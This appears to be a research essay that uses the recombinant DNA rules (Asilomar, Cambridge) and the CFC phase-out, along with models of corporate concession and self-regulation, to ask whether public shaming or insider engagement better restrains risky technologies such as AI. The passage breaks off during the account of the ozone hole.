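# Shaming campaigns or insider engagement: what has restrained risky technologies, and what that suggests for AI companies

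## What counts as shaming, engagement and lasting restraint?

People who think a technology is dangerous have long disagreed about how to deal with those who build it. Some treat the builders as wrongdoers, naming companies in public, calling boycotts and pressing governments to step in. Others work for those companies, advise them or negotiate with them, believing that people close to a technology can do most to make it safer. Activists and experts have tried both approaches, often at the same time, with recombinant DNA (genes spliced from one organism into another), chlorofluorocarbons or CFCs (gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, which destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere), tobacco, nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops.

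People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice. In 2023 groups such as PauseAI began protesting for a halt to the training of more powerful models, while others with the same fears worked at the companies that train them. Most of the evidence on which approach leads to lasting safety rules comes from the older technologies, because only those have been around long enough to show whether the rules held.

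### The range between shaming and engagement

A shaming campaign is public pressure that names a company, an industry or a group of people as wrongdoers to make them or the state change course. Greenpeace ran one in 1995, when Royal Dutch Shell planned to sink Brent Spar, an obsolete oil storage tank, in the Atlantic. Governments backed Shell's plan, so Greenpeace appealed to motorists instead. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 40% at one point, and Shell abandoned the plan, according to the economists Georgy Egorov and Bard Harstad in *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive* (LSE USAPP blog, 2018).

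Insider engagement means trying to change a technology by working in, advising or negotiating with the organisations that build it. The clearest examples come from ordinary business. In 2005 Walmart began working with the Environmental Defense Fund, an American conservation group, to reduce Walmart's environmental footprint. In 2007 the group opened an office in the company's home town of Bentonville, Arkansas. According to *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016), Walmart gained expertise, a better reputation and some protection from harsher critics from the partnership.

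Much activism falls somewhere between the two. A lawsuit is as adversarial as a boycott, but a judge decides it and the result can bind the company. Expert lobbying goes through officials. Charlie Harrison's survey of past protests against technologies, *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), credits scientists who advised US government departments with pushing for a stricter treaty on CFCs. Environmental groups can also bargain with electric utilities while American state commissions review the utilities' rates. *Negotiating with Environmental Activists in the Shadow of Regulation* (2025) reports that utilities settled more often with groups that had protested less recently. The utilities may have been rewarding restraint, or groups that protest a lot may ask for more.

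Employee protest falls between shaming and insider engagement. The Google staff who walked out in 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment allegations were insiders using outsiders' methods. In *How Activists Collaboratively Divide the Labor of Making Change*, a study of LGBT rights campaigning, Buchter and Lobbedez (2025) distinguish an activist's position, inside or outside the organisation, from their posture, persuasive or disruptive.

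The public receives a complaint differently depending on whether it comes from inside or outside a company. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Ninova-Solovykh, Wahl and Einwiller (2025) analysed 279 responses from Americans who read about a protest over climate policy at an invented retailer. Versions of the story varied in whether the protesters were employees or activists, and whether their language was peaceful or aggressive. Participants judged the employees more legitimate than the activists, and aggressive activists least legitimate of all. The study measured opinions of the protesters and the company, so it doesn't show whether such protests change a company's policy.

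One organisation can also move between engagement and shaming. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), an animal rights group, worked with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years, broke off in 2009 in a dispute over how suppliers slaughter chickens, and then launched its "McCruelty" campaign. Burger King kept talking to the group during this time. PETA also buys shares in restaurant chains so that it can threaten a shareholder resolution if private talks fail, as Baron, Neale and Rao describe.

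PETA's case shows how shaming differs from enemy framing, which presents the builders of a technology as opponents to defeat rather than people to solve a problem with. A group can accuse a company of cruelty and still want a deal with it. The difference matters for AI because campaigners disagree over whether to treat the companies' employees as opponents or possible allies.

### Why a company gives way

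Baron and Diermeier (2007), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, describe an activist campaign as a demand, a reward that the activist promises if the company complies, and a harm that the activist threatens if it refuses. Leave the reward aside for a moment. Write c for the cost of the concession (the change that the company makes in response to pressure), p for the chance that the campaign succeeds if the company resists, and L for the loss that the company then suffers. Resistance costs p × L on average, so a company that cares only about money will concede when

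c < p × L.

Suppose a campaign demands a change that would cost a company $10 million, and the company sees a 30% chance of losing $50 million if it refuses. The expected loss from refusing is 0.3 × $50 million = $15 million, so conceding is cheaper and the company concedes. It would do the same if it put the chance of that loss at anything above 20%.

If the same campaigners, with the same 30% chance of inflicting a 50 million dollar loss, demanded a change that would cost 1 billion, the company would refuse, because its expected loss from resisting would still be only 15 million. Even if the campaigners were certain to win, the company would lose 50 million by resisting and 1 billion by giving in. At a 30% chance, they would have to threaten a loss of more than 3.3 billion dollars before the concession made financial sense. On this arithmetic, a campaign may win a label or an audit fairly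 easily but fail when it asks a company to abandon its main product. That would take a threat on the scale of the business, which usually means a law.

A reward lowers the net cost of conceding. If a concession costs a company 18 million dollars, a threat worth 15 million is not enough. Adding a public endorsement worth 5 million to the company cuts the net cost to 13 million, which is less than the company would lose if the threat were carried out. Engagement often works by lowering this cost, since an adviser who knows the subject can also find a cheaper way to comply.

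The size of L depends partly on the market. Egorov and Harstad argue in the LSE USAPP blog that boycotts do most damage in competitive industries, where customers can find a close substitute and margins are thin. Drivers who avoided Shell could buy petrol from someone else. Nestlé, which had a dominant position in food and drink, held out for more than a decade against a boycott over its marketing of infant formula, until regulators in many places stepped in. Two cases chosen to illustrate a theory are weak evidence for it, but the mechanism is plausible.

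Confrontation by one group can also help another group obtain more. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's confrontational wing helps or harms its moderate wing. Baron, Neale and Rao studied the helpful version in an online experiment in which participants played two internet companies and two privacy groups. One group threatened a damaging hacking campaign. The other could work with only one company, and its endorsement would shield that company from the attack. The more harm the hackers threatened, the more the companies offered the cooperative group. The rules of the game produced much of this result, since they guaranteed that the endorsement worked as a shield, and the researchers present the experiment as a way to calibrate their model, not to test it.

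The inequality leaves out a good deal, including managers' consciences and a company's fear that meeting one cheap demand will invite another. But it does show why a concession may not last. A company that conceded because p × L was large may find a few years later that the public has lost interest and the threat has shrunk, while it still pays for the concession every year. Unless something makes the concession hard to withdraw, the company then has no financial reason to keep it.

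The same reasoning covers self-regulation, meaning safety rules that an industry or profession writes and enforces for itself. Here the threat is usually a law, and a company adopts voluntary rules when they cost less than the regulation it expects. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, work this out for pollution. In their model a regulator offers a firm a voluntary agreement, and if the talks fail the regulator asks the legislature for a mandatory limit, which passes with probability p. The firm accepts the agreement only if it costs no more than

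p × (cost of the mandatory limit) + (1 − p) × (cost of what the firm already does).

Suppose the limit would cost the firm $100 million and has a 40% chance of passing, and the firm's present measures cost $10 million. The firm will then accept any agreement that costs up to $46 million.

Firms can bring that figure down in advance. In the model, the regulator has to put in effort to raise p, the chance of a law, and puts in less when a law would achieve less. A firm that voluntarily cleans up a little leaves less for a law to achieve, and so makes one less likely. If it spends 15 million instead of 10 million, for example, the chance drops to 25%, and the most it would accept in an agreement falls by 10 million, to about 36 million. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that self-regulation leaves society worse off when the regulator goes on to make a voluntary agreement, but better off when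 legislation is the regulator's only tool.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In its model, consumers have to pay to organise and lobby, and firms clean up just enough to make lobbying not worth the cost. Both sides benefit, provided that the early clean-up does not weaken the consumers' position if they decide to lobby anyway. The two papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions on that point. In the other paper, voluntary action reduces the threat of a law, whereas in this one, consumers who do go to the legislature end up with more pollution control in total than they would have won without the voluntary action.

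Maxwell and colleagues report that American releases of seventeen toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation then covered them. Releases were lower in states where a larger share of people belonged to conservation groups, which the economists used as a proxy for the threat of regulation. Membership is a rough proxy, though, and bad publicity alone could have pushed some companies to cut releases, because the federal government began requiring public disclosure of them in 1987.

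Much may therefore depend on whether a credible regulator stands behind the pressure. In the model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017), firms without an active regulator regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, and activists gain. When a regulator is active, firms regulate themselves to keep it from stepping in, and activists lose. Some of the scholars reviewed in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) nevertheless hold that voluntary schemes work best under a strong threat of regulation. Larger samples would be needed to show how often such schemes work at all.

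### Four tests for a rule

A concession or law may achieve little, whether it follows a campaign or years of patient advice. Four tests allow a fair comparison of the two approaches.

One test of lasting restraint is whether the rule is binding, meaning that a government or court can enforce it. The Rainforest Action Network, a confrontational environmental group, once targeted Citigroup for financing projects that threatened ecosystems and indigenous peoples. Citigroup eventually joined three other banks in setting up the Equator Principles, a set of standards for the projects they finance, and a decade later 80 banks in 34 countries had signed up. That is impressive reach for a voluntary code, but banks can also choose to leave it.

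A rule is durable if it is still in force, and still constrains behaviour, after attention has moved on and the rule has become burdensome. The survival of a rule that never burdens anyone shows little. Government action doesn't guarantee durability either. A German coalition of Social Democrats and Greens decided to phase out nuclear power slowly, but Angela Merkel's government later undid that decision, then changed course again after the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

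It also matters whether a rule addressed the real hazard, since even a binding rule that lasts for decades can miss it. Public pressure often builds after an accident, discovery or scandal that suddenly makes a risk vivid but may have little to do with the technology. *Go Mobilize* (2023), Harrison's longer study of the European protests against GM crops, attributes the turn in public opinion partly to mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, though neither had any logical connection with GM food. A rule prompted by such an event may restrict something harmless, or address a visible minor risk and leave the main one alone.

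The last test is whether something else could explain the outcome. In September 2011 a research project called SPICE postponed an outdoor experiment related to spraying sunlight-reflecting particles into the stratosphere. An open letter against the experiment, which more than 50 organisations eventually signed, came out later the same day, and the team cancelled the experiment the following April. The letter came out too late to cause the postponement, and the project's principal scientist blamed the cancellation on a conflict of interest, since several engineers had applied for a patent on a balloon. But Harrison notes that the team had also expected opposition when it postponed the work, so the critics probably deserve some of the credit.

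### How much difference did protest make?

A campaign's counterfactual effect is how much more likely an outcome was with the campaign than without it. If a ban had a 70% chance with protests and a 30% chance without them, the protests' effect was 40 percentage points. Nobody can observe what the chance would have been without protests, so every estimate depends on judgement.

Harrison estimated that protest raised the chance of Europe's de facto moratorium on new GM crops in the late 1990s by 30 to 50 percentage points, of Germany's exit from nuclear power by 10 to 30, and of the first national bans on CFCs in the late 1970s by 5 to 25. Even taken at face value, the figures for nuclear power and CFCs are modest. A 10-point increase, for example, might take an outcome from 40% likely to 50%.

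Harrison's estimates are less reliable than they look. Harrison spent two to four hours researching each case, warned readers that important factors might be missing, and disclosed having taken part in several AI protests. The post calls its ranges confidence intervals, but they express one person's uncertainty and are not based on sampling. The original definition of the protests' effect subtracted the chance of the event without protests from 100%, which wrongly assumed that the protests had made the event certain. Harrison revised it after a reader, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out that this overstated the effect. The GM figure has the firmest basis, since *Go Mobilize* drew on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six expert historians.

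Harrison's estimates are also of limited use for comparing shaming with engagement. Harrison counts public advocacy of any kind as protest, including media campaigns that publicised scientific findings, so the estimates cover much more than shaming. Harrison gives no comparable estimates for the effect of working with the companies.

The choice of cases also biases the evidence. Harrison looked for technologies where protest might have made a difference, which is a reasonable way to learn whether protest can ever work but a misleading way to estimate how often it does. Suppose activists run 100 campaigns and win 10. If historians write about all ten wins but only five of the losses, readers will see ten wins in fifteen and estimate a 67% success rate, when the true rate is 10%. Only a count that includes the forgotten failures can correct this.

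The targets are unusual as well. Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are "Named and Shamed" by Activists* (2014) summarises research by the sociologist Tim Bartley and a colleague on the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s. They found that large companies with prominent brands and good reputations were "nearly guaranteed" to become targets. Those companies have the most to lose from bad publicity, so the same tactics might do much less to a supplier that the public has never heard of.

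Some of the bias instead hides activists' successes. Egorov and Harstad point out that many companies concede minor demands before activists can start a boycott. Lists of boycotts omit these early successes. A reader of Harrison's survey argued similarly that once a protest has helped to stop a technology, people assume the technology would have failed anyway.

Engagement is even harder to score because its successes and failures mostly happen out of public view. An engineer who talks colleagues out of a dangerous test makes no news, and neither does one who tries and fails. The public hears mostly from insiders. Some have reason to believe that staying was worthwhile, and others have reason to justify having left.

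## Did scientists' own rules for recombinant DNA last?

Recombinant DNA is a good case for comparing insider engagement with confrontation because people tried both within about two years. In 1974 molecular biologists paused some of their own experiments, and in 1975 they drafted safety rules for resuming them. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, questioned biologists at public hearings and then suspended part of their work.

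To make recombinant DNA, scientists use an enzyme to cut a gene out of one organism's DNA and join it to DNA from another, often of a different species. They usually put the combined DNA into bacteria, which copy the foreign gene as they multiply and sometimes make the protein it codes for.

Alarm about recombinant DNA began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene through the population, and called her supervisor, Paul Berg. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg at first saw no real danger. He postponed the experiment after consulting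 colleagues.

Laboratory habits at the time made an escape easy to imagine. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) describes researchers handling viruses on open tables and drawing up cultures by mouth through pipettes plugged only with cotton. This is an insider's account, since Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, when it issued its safety rules.

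### A pause, a conference and a rulebook

By 1973 a newly isolated enzyme had made splicing much easier. Biologists at a conference that June voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers, and the academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it. The other would link DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can multiply inside bacteria. The committee also urged caution about splicing animal DNA in general, asked NIH to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

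*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study of the episode as a possible precedent for work on AI safety, reports that everyone kept to the pause even though nobody could enforce it. Some biologists resented it. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes a Swiss biologist who had heard the suspicion that the Americans, who already had their first results, wanted to keep others from catching up. But the pause lasted only seven months and everyone expected it to end, so it is weak evidence of how long scientists would hold back with no end in sight.

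The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with 16 journalists who had agreed not to file stories until it ended. Working groups had drafted proposals for ranking experiments by hazard, and many participants suspected that people outside their speciality would end up restricting it. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the pause lifted without strict categories. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner argued for using weakened organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that safety would not depend on physical containment alone.

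On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained how courts might treat an infected worker or neighbour, and suggested that the US secretary of labor might gain authority over the experiments. Fredrickson recalls that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. The organisers wrote a statement overnight and presented it to the conference the next morning. It allowed most work to resume under safeguards matched to the risk, and postponed some experiments. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson. A day later, NIH's new advisory committee adopted it as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

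NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They used Brenner's idea of biological containment and set four levels of physical containment, from P1, the least restrictive, to P4, a maximum-security laboratory, with riskier experiments assigned to higher levels. NIH made compliance a condition of its grants, so a university that ignored the rules could lose funding. A private company without grants faced no such penalty, although Grace reports that others followed the guidelines voluntarily.

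Even grant holders did not always follow the rules. Yi notes that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, breached them during the race to clone the insulin gene. In *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), two activists pointed out that the guidelines called for strict microbiological technique that few molecular biologists had learned, and cited a report of a laboratory that often ignored the guidelines. These examples don't show how common violations were.

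NIH did not relax the rules substantially until the end of 1978. By then many biologists had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut bacterium, a view that gained support at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts. Cassata and de Chadarevian show that the European Molecular Biology Organization, an association of leading scientists, also pressed for looser American rules. The relaxation soon made a new high-containment laboratory in Heidelberg obsolete. Grace writes that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

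Congress could have extended the rules to private firms. It debated more than a dozen bills between 1976 and 1978 and passed none, according to *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber 2025), a German study of how historians have told the story. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have sent federal inspectors into laboratories and let communities set stricter rules. Representative Paul Rogers's bill would have left most enforcement to local committees. Park and Thacher report that some drug companies came to support a federal law in 1977, mainly because they hoped it would override local ones. Meanwhile, many biologists said publicly that their earlier warnings had been exaggerated.

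The NIH guidelines still exist after half a century. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, institutions must report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, and since June 2025 they have had to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins, and cut paperwork for low-risk research. Under the draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), an institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its laboratory work with biohazards or risk its funding. Compliance would still be voluntary for everyone else, including private companies without NIH grants.

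The government itself now limits the most dangerous experiments. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a July 2026 White House policy that restricts "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means work that could make a pathogen more harmful.

### The hearings in Cambridge

Some of the people who confronted the biologists were biologists themselves. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that grew out of protests against the Vietnam War, had sent an open letter to the Asilomar conference. Its signatories argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own, and asked for a longer pause until the public had a say. Copies circulated on the third morning, but the participants never formally discussed it.

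A year later Harvard planned a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA work. Several of its own biology professors objected, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to watch an internal review. In June 1976 a local newspaper put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and the story reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been feuding with the university for years. Science for the People gave him another argument by warning that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre.

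Vellucci opened the first hearing on 23 June, the day NIH published its guidelines. He told the scientists to avoid jargon, asked whether they could guarantee zero risk, and proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA work in the city. After a second hearing in July, the council voted for a shorter pause. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) describes it as a three-month moratorium on all such work, while Park and Thacher say it lasted six months and covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The council's review board reported in January 1977, about six months after the vote, so the pause on riskier work probably lasted that long.

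The board consisted of Cambridge residents with no stake in the research, including a nurse, a social worker, two physicians and an engineer. They met for more than four months and heard 75 hours of testimony. They decided the work could go ahead, but under stricter conditions than NIH's. In February 1977 the city turned their advice into an ordinance that banned P4 work, made the NIH guidelines compulsory and set up a city biohazards committee. The rules also required training for laboratory workers and gave technicians a place on each institution's review committee, according to the National Library of Medicine.

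Some scientists found that this constrained their work. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist who had helped organise Asilomar, complained that Cambridge prohibited research that NIH allowed. Harvard's biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT or as far away as New York while their laboratory was under construction.

Leber thinks historians have nevertheless made too much of Cambridge. The ordinance mostly followed the NIH guidelines, and Harvard got its laboratory. By the time the building was ready, NIH had loosened the rules, so nobody used it for P3 experiments. Leber also argues that the hearings largely moved a dispute between two camps of scientists into a public hall. These are fair objections to calling Cambridge a revolution in democracy. But the city had turned a grant condition into law, which could also bind companies that had never applied for a grant.

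### Why a biotechnology company wanted the rules back

The ordinance nearly disappeared through neglect. In 1978 the city accidentally repealed it by passing another ordinance. By the spring of 1979 the biohazards committee had lost too many members to enforce anything, and the activists had largely turned to wider issues, such as cloning and human genetic engineering. The mistake came to light only in 1980, when Biogen, a new biotechnology company, wrote to ask about opening a laboratory in the city.

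Biogen could have benefited from the mistake. As a private company it had no NIH grants to lose, and one of its investors had warned that Cambridge's rules would limit its work. But it worked with the city on a new ordinance. Scheffler found two reasons in the company's internal documents. Biogen's scientific advisers wanted a site close to Harvard and MIT, and its finance chief reasoned that Cambridge had already been through its dispute over recombinant DNA, while neighbouring towns might be about to start theirs.

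The company accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees, but it refused to go through a full public permit review every year, because the city could then have shut down an expensive plant at any time. The council replaced the annual review with an annual inspection and created a separate process for large-scale production. It passed the revised ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci voting against.

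Another company's experience suggests that Biogen had judged the risk correctly. The Genetics Institute, co-founded by a Harvard biologist, first tried neighbouring Somerville. Somerville had no rules on recombinant DNA, and 200 residents turned up to question the plan. The city withheld a permit and began to consider a ban, so the company left. It then found space in Boston, where hundreds of residents attended hearings and the city wrote rules much like Cambridge's. In 1982 the company moved to Cambridge.

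A company facing a boycott makes a similar calculation, except that here a rule removes the threat. If a laboratory costs $10 million and a town without rules has a 20% chance of blocking it after construction begins, the company's expected loss is $2 million. It therefore gains from any settled rule that costs less than that.

Banks cared about local approval even more than the companies did. Venture investors wanted to pay for scientists, not buildings, so biotechnology companies needed ordinary construction loans for their laboratories. Laboratories could cost four times as much as offices and were hard to convert to other uses. Lenders saw local opposition as a risk to their money, so they asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a borrower had been through the city's approval process. The industry's trade association, the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, later offered towns a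 model ordinance based largely on Cambridge's. From 2009 it rated communities' readiness for biotechnology from bronze to platinum, and copying Cambridge was the clearest way to reach the top rating. Scheffler counts 90 communities in Greater Boston that had rules on recombinant DNA by 2024.

The rules had legal force as well as commercial support. In the mid-1980s a consulting firm challenged another Cambridge health regulation, on toxic chemicals, and the state's highest court upheld the city's power to set stricter rules than federal law.

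The industry's support also changed the rules. The trade association's model ordinance gave decisions to local health boards instead of public hearings, which made approval more predictable and gave residents less say. Vellucci dropped his opposition once biotechnology promised jobs and taxes. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled that before a 1982 hearing the mayor privately promised to "roast" him in public and told him not to worry.

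NIH's guidelines concentrated on work inside the laboratory and neglected what came out of it. Cambridge residents raised that question, and the local rules addressed it. The review board discovered that many homes near Biogen's site relied on wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which leaked into basements, and Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before releasing it. Despite this agreement, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in June 1982. The company's president was soon sampling water from the drains and answering to city officials.

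The Boston pattern may not be typical. Genentech settled in South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation elsewhere in the area, and another company, Cetus, put its laboratories in a neighbouring town for similar reasons. Boston's companies could have done the same if they had cared less about being near Harvard and MIT.

### Responsible self-government or a closed door?

Admirers of Asilomar point out that the scientists raised the alarm themselves, before any accident and before most of the public had heard of the technique. They stopped promising work even though this hurt their careers somewhat, and they wrote rules strict enough to annoy many of them. It is hard to think of a company that has done as much voluntarily.

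Critics answer that the scientists also decided who could take part and what counted as a risk. Berg chose the participants, nearly all of them biologists, and the organisers excluded the genetic engineering of humans and military uses from the agenda. Baltimore told the opening session that if the group could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Money was also at stake. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause, and Yi says Berg knew of the effort. At the Cambridge hearing, Jonathan King, an MIT biologist in Science for the People, compared guidelines from NIH, which paid for the research, to safety rules written by the tobacco industry.

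These readings are compatible, because people can fear a danger and also want to keep control over the response to it. In a 1974 talk, Baltimore acknowledged that scientists were caught between their own interests and the public's. It is harder to tell whether the scientists' rules kept a law from passing, as economic models of self-regulation would predict. The timing fits, since Congress gave up on a law in the same year that biologists persuaded NIH to relax its rules. But growing evidence that the risk was small would have weakened the case for a law even without Asilomar.

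If scientists hoped to keep outsiders away, Asilomar made that harder. The public learned from the call for a pause that experts were frightened, and opponents used it for years. Vellucci would have had much less reason to hold a hearing without the biologists' warning. In 1981 a Somerville alderman asked the Genetics Institute's scientists how they expected residents to feel, given that scientists like them had found the work frightening five years earlier.

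### How to score a danger that did not appear

None of the feared hazards had materialised by 1991, but Fredrickson argued that year that neither this nor the technology's enormous benefits should count in judging Asilomar, since nobody in 1975 could have known about either. That is the right way to judge the decision to pause. If well-informed people had put the chance of an epidemic that killed a million at one in a thousand, the expected toll would have been 1,000 deaths. Delaying some experiments by seven months would then have been reasonable, even though the epidemic would almost certainly not have happened.

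Grace separately asks whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. The scientists' rules were less successful by that standard. They probably made accidents rarer, and Berg later counted better physical safety in laboratories among Asilomar's most important results. But the rules did not bind companies, and at least one leading team broke them when it stood to gain from doing so. One careless laboratory might have been enough to cause an epidemic if an escaped organism could have started one.

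The relaxation of the rules in 1978 shouldn't by itself count as a failure to last, because rules written in ignorance ought to loosen when evidence shows that the danger is smaller than people feared. But many of the scientists who judged the evidence also wanted to do the experiments. Charles Weiner, a historian at MIT, warned a scientific conference in 1979 that the public would see biologists as self-serving if they now dismissed their earlier fears as politics. The biologists turned out to be right about the risk, so we can't tell from this case whether they would have kept strict rules for decades if the danger had been real and their rivals had been racing ahead.

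On the narrower tests, the Cambridge ordinance did better than the NIH guidelines. A court could enforce it, it covered private companies, and it has lasted apart from a gap of two or three years. Confrontation led to its passage, but it came back after the gap because a company and its lenders found it useful. They never had to choose between the ordinance and their main product, because the 1981 version allowed the large-scale production that Biogen wanted.

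## Who ended the use of CFCs?

The danger from CFCs proved to be real, unlike the danger biologists feared from recombinant DNA. The treaty restricting CFCs is now almost forty years old, and historians and participants disagree about who deserves the credit.

General Motors' laboratories developed CFCs in the 1920s. They made good refrigerants because they were cheap and did not poison people. By the 1970s manufacturers also used them to propel sprays, blow bubbles into plastic foam and clean electronic parts. The American chemical company DuPont, which sold them as Freon, owned more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

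CFCs are safe to handle because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that holds most of the ozone. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which start a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide. A loose oxygen atom then frees the chlorine, which can destroy many more ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer lets more of this light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

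### The boycott of spray cans

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published this theory in 1974. The British scientist James Lovelock had recently found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air, and Molina and Rowland worked out what would happen to them. They then held a press conference with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, where they called for a boycott and a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant. They warned that losing 10% of the ozone layer could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States.

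*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes how the industry responded by running newspaper advertisements attacking the science and trying to blacklist researchers. One trade magazine suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents. Some of the paper's writers helped to run the ozone treaty, so they are not neutral.

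DuPont helped pay for academic research on the theory and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. In a June 1975 newspaper advertisement, it also promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone. Campaigners reminded the company of that promise for the next thirteen years.

The industry split over CFCs before the research was finished. On 17 June 1975 SC Johnson, a maker of household products, announced that it had removed CFCs from its production lines. The company's own account, *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, credits the convictions of its chief executive, Sam Johnson, who recalled another executive shouting that he would ruin the industry. As a result of the decision, SC Johnson left the aerosol business in several countries and gave up the British antiperspirant market, which it had led. But propane and isobutane were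 cheaper propellants, and the company eventually saved millions of dollars.

SC Johnson also bought full-page advertisements and labelled its cans as free of the suspect gases. Shoppers could now choose a safer can, so rivals that kept using CFCs risked losing customers. Gillette and other companies soon switched. Oregon banned CFC sprays and New York required warning labels. By the time federal agencies banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978, almost every American manufacturer had already stopped using the gases.

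In the earlier inequality, c, the cost of this concession, was close to zero and for some companies negative. Suppose a manufacturer spends $2 million on new filling equipment and then saves $1 million a year on propellant. It breaks even after two years, even if the boycott never reduces its sales. When conceding costs so little, almost any threat is enough to make a company do it. Yet most companies kept buying CFCs until the chemists called for a boycott. Harrison's modest figure for protest's effect on the first national bans may therefore be a little low, although the scientific warning alone might have moved some companies.

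A boycott had little chance of working against refrigerators. A family that wanted to avoid CFCs in 1975 could buy a roll-on deodorant, but could not easily find an ordinary refrigerator that worked without them. Because customers had no cleaner rival to switch to, a boycott threatened manufacturers with only a small loss. Giving up CFCs would have cost them enormously, because they had no good coolant to use instead.

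### How the pressure faded

The campaign against CFC sprays hurt DuPont. Up to a quarter of its CFC business was at stake, and the fall in demand left American producers with idle plants. CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. Most European governments refused to follow the American ban, so producers such as ICI in Britain kept selling CFCs for sprays, and American producers lost about 20% of the world market. CFCs had become a poor business for DuPont by the time it had to decide whether to defend them again.

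In 1980, after the US National Academy of Sciences forecast a 16% loss of ozone, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits to other uses and eventually banning CFCs. DuPont helped found a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe think the industry hardly needed the group. The public had lost interest once CFCs were out of sprays, the Reagan administration disliked regulation, and in 1982 and 1983 the academy cut its forecast to between 2% and 4%.

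DuPont also stopped looking for substitutes, on which it had spent some $70 million in the late 1970s, according to Falkner in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its scientists had identified several candidates, but all were either too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that the candidates "could never hope to compete" on price. Greenpeace, in *Du Pont*, a hostile account of the company, blames the lack of political pressure under Reagan. The two explanations are compatible, since nobody would buy an expensive gas while cheap CFCs were legal, and DuPont no longer expected a law against CFCs.

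By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the reduction from sprays. The boycott had removed CFCs from spray cans, which people handled themselves, and much of the public then lost interest in the other uses. Diplomats also made little progress. The Vienna Convention, which 34 countries agreed to in March 1985, promised cooperation on research and mentioned CFCs only in an annex.

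### The ozone hole and DuPont's reversal

Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica had vanished every spring since at least 1981. Forecasters had expected a slow decline over many decades. Nobody had yet proved the cause, but Joseph Farman, who led the research, confidently blamed CFCs in interviews. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the image of a "hole" drew attention that a falling trend could not have. Unlike the scares that helped turn Europeans against GM food, this trigger event came from the hazard itself.

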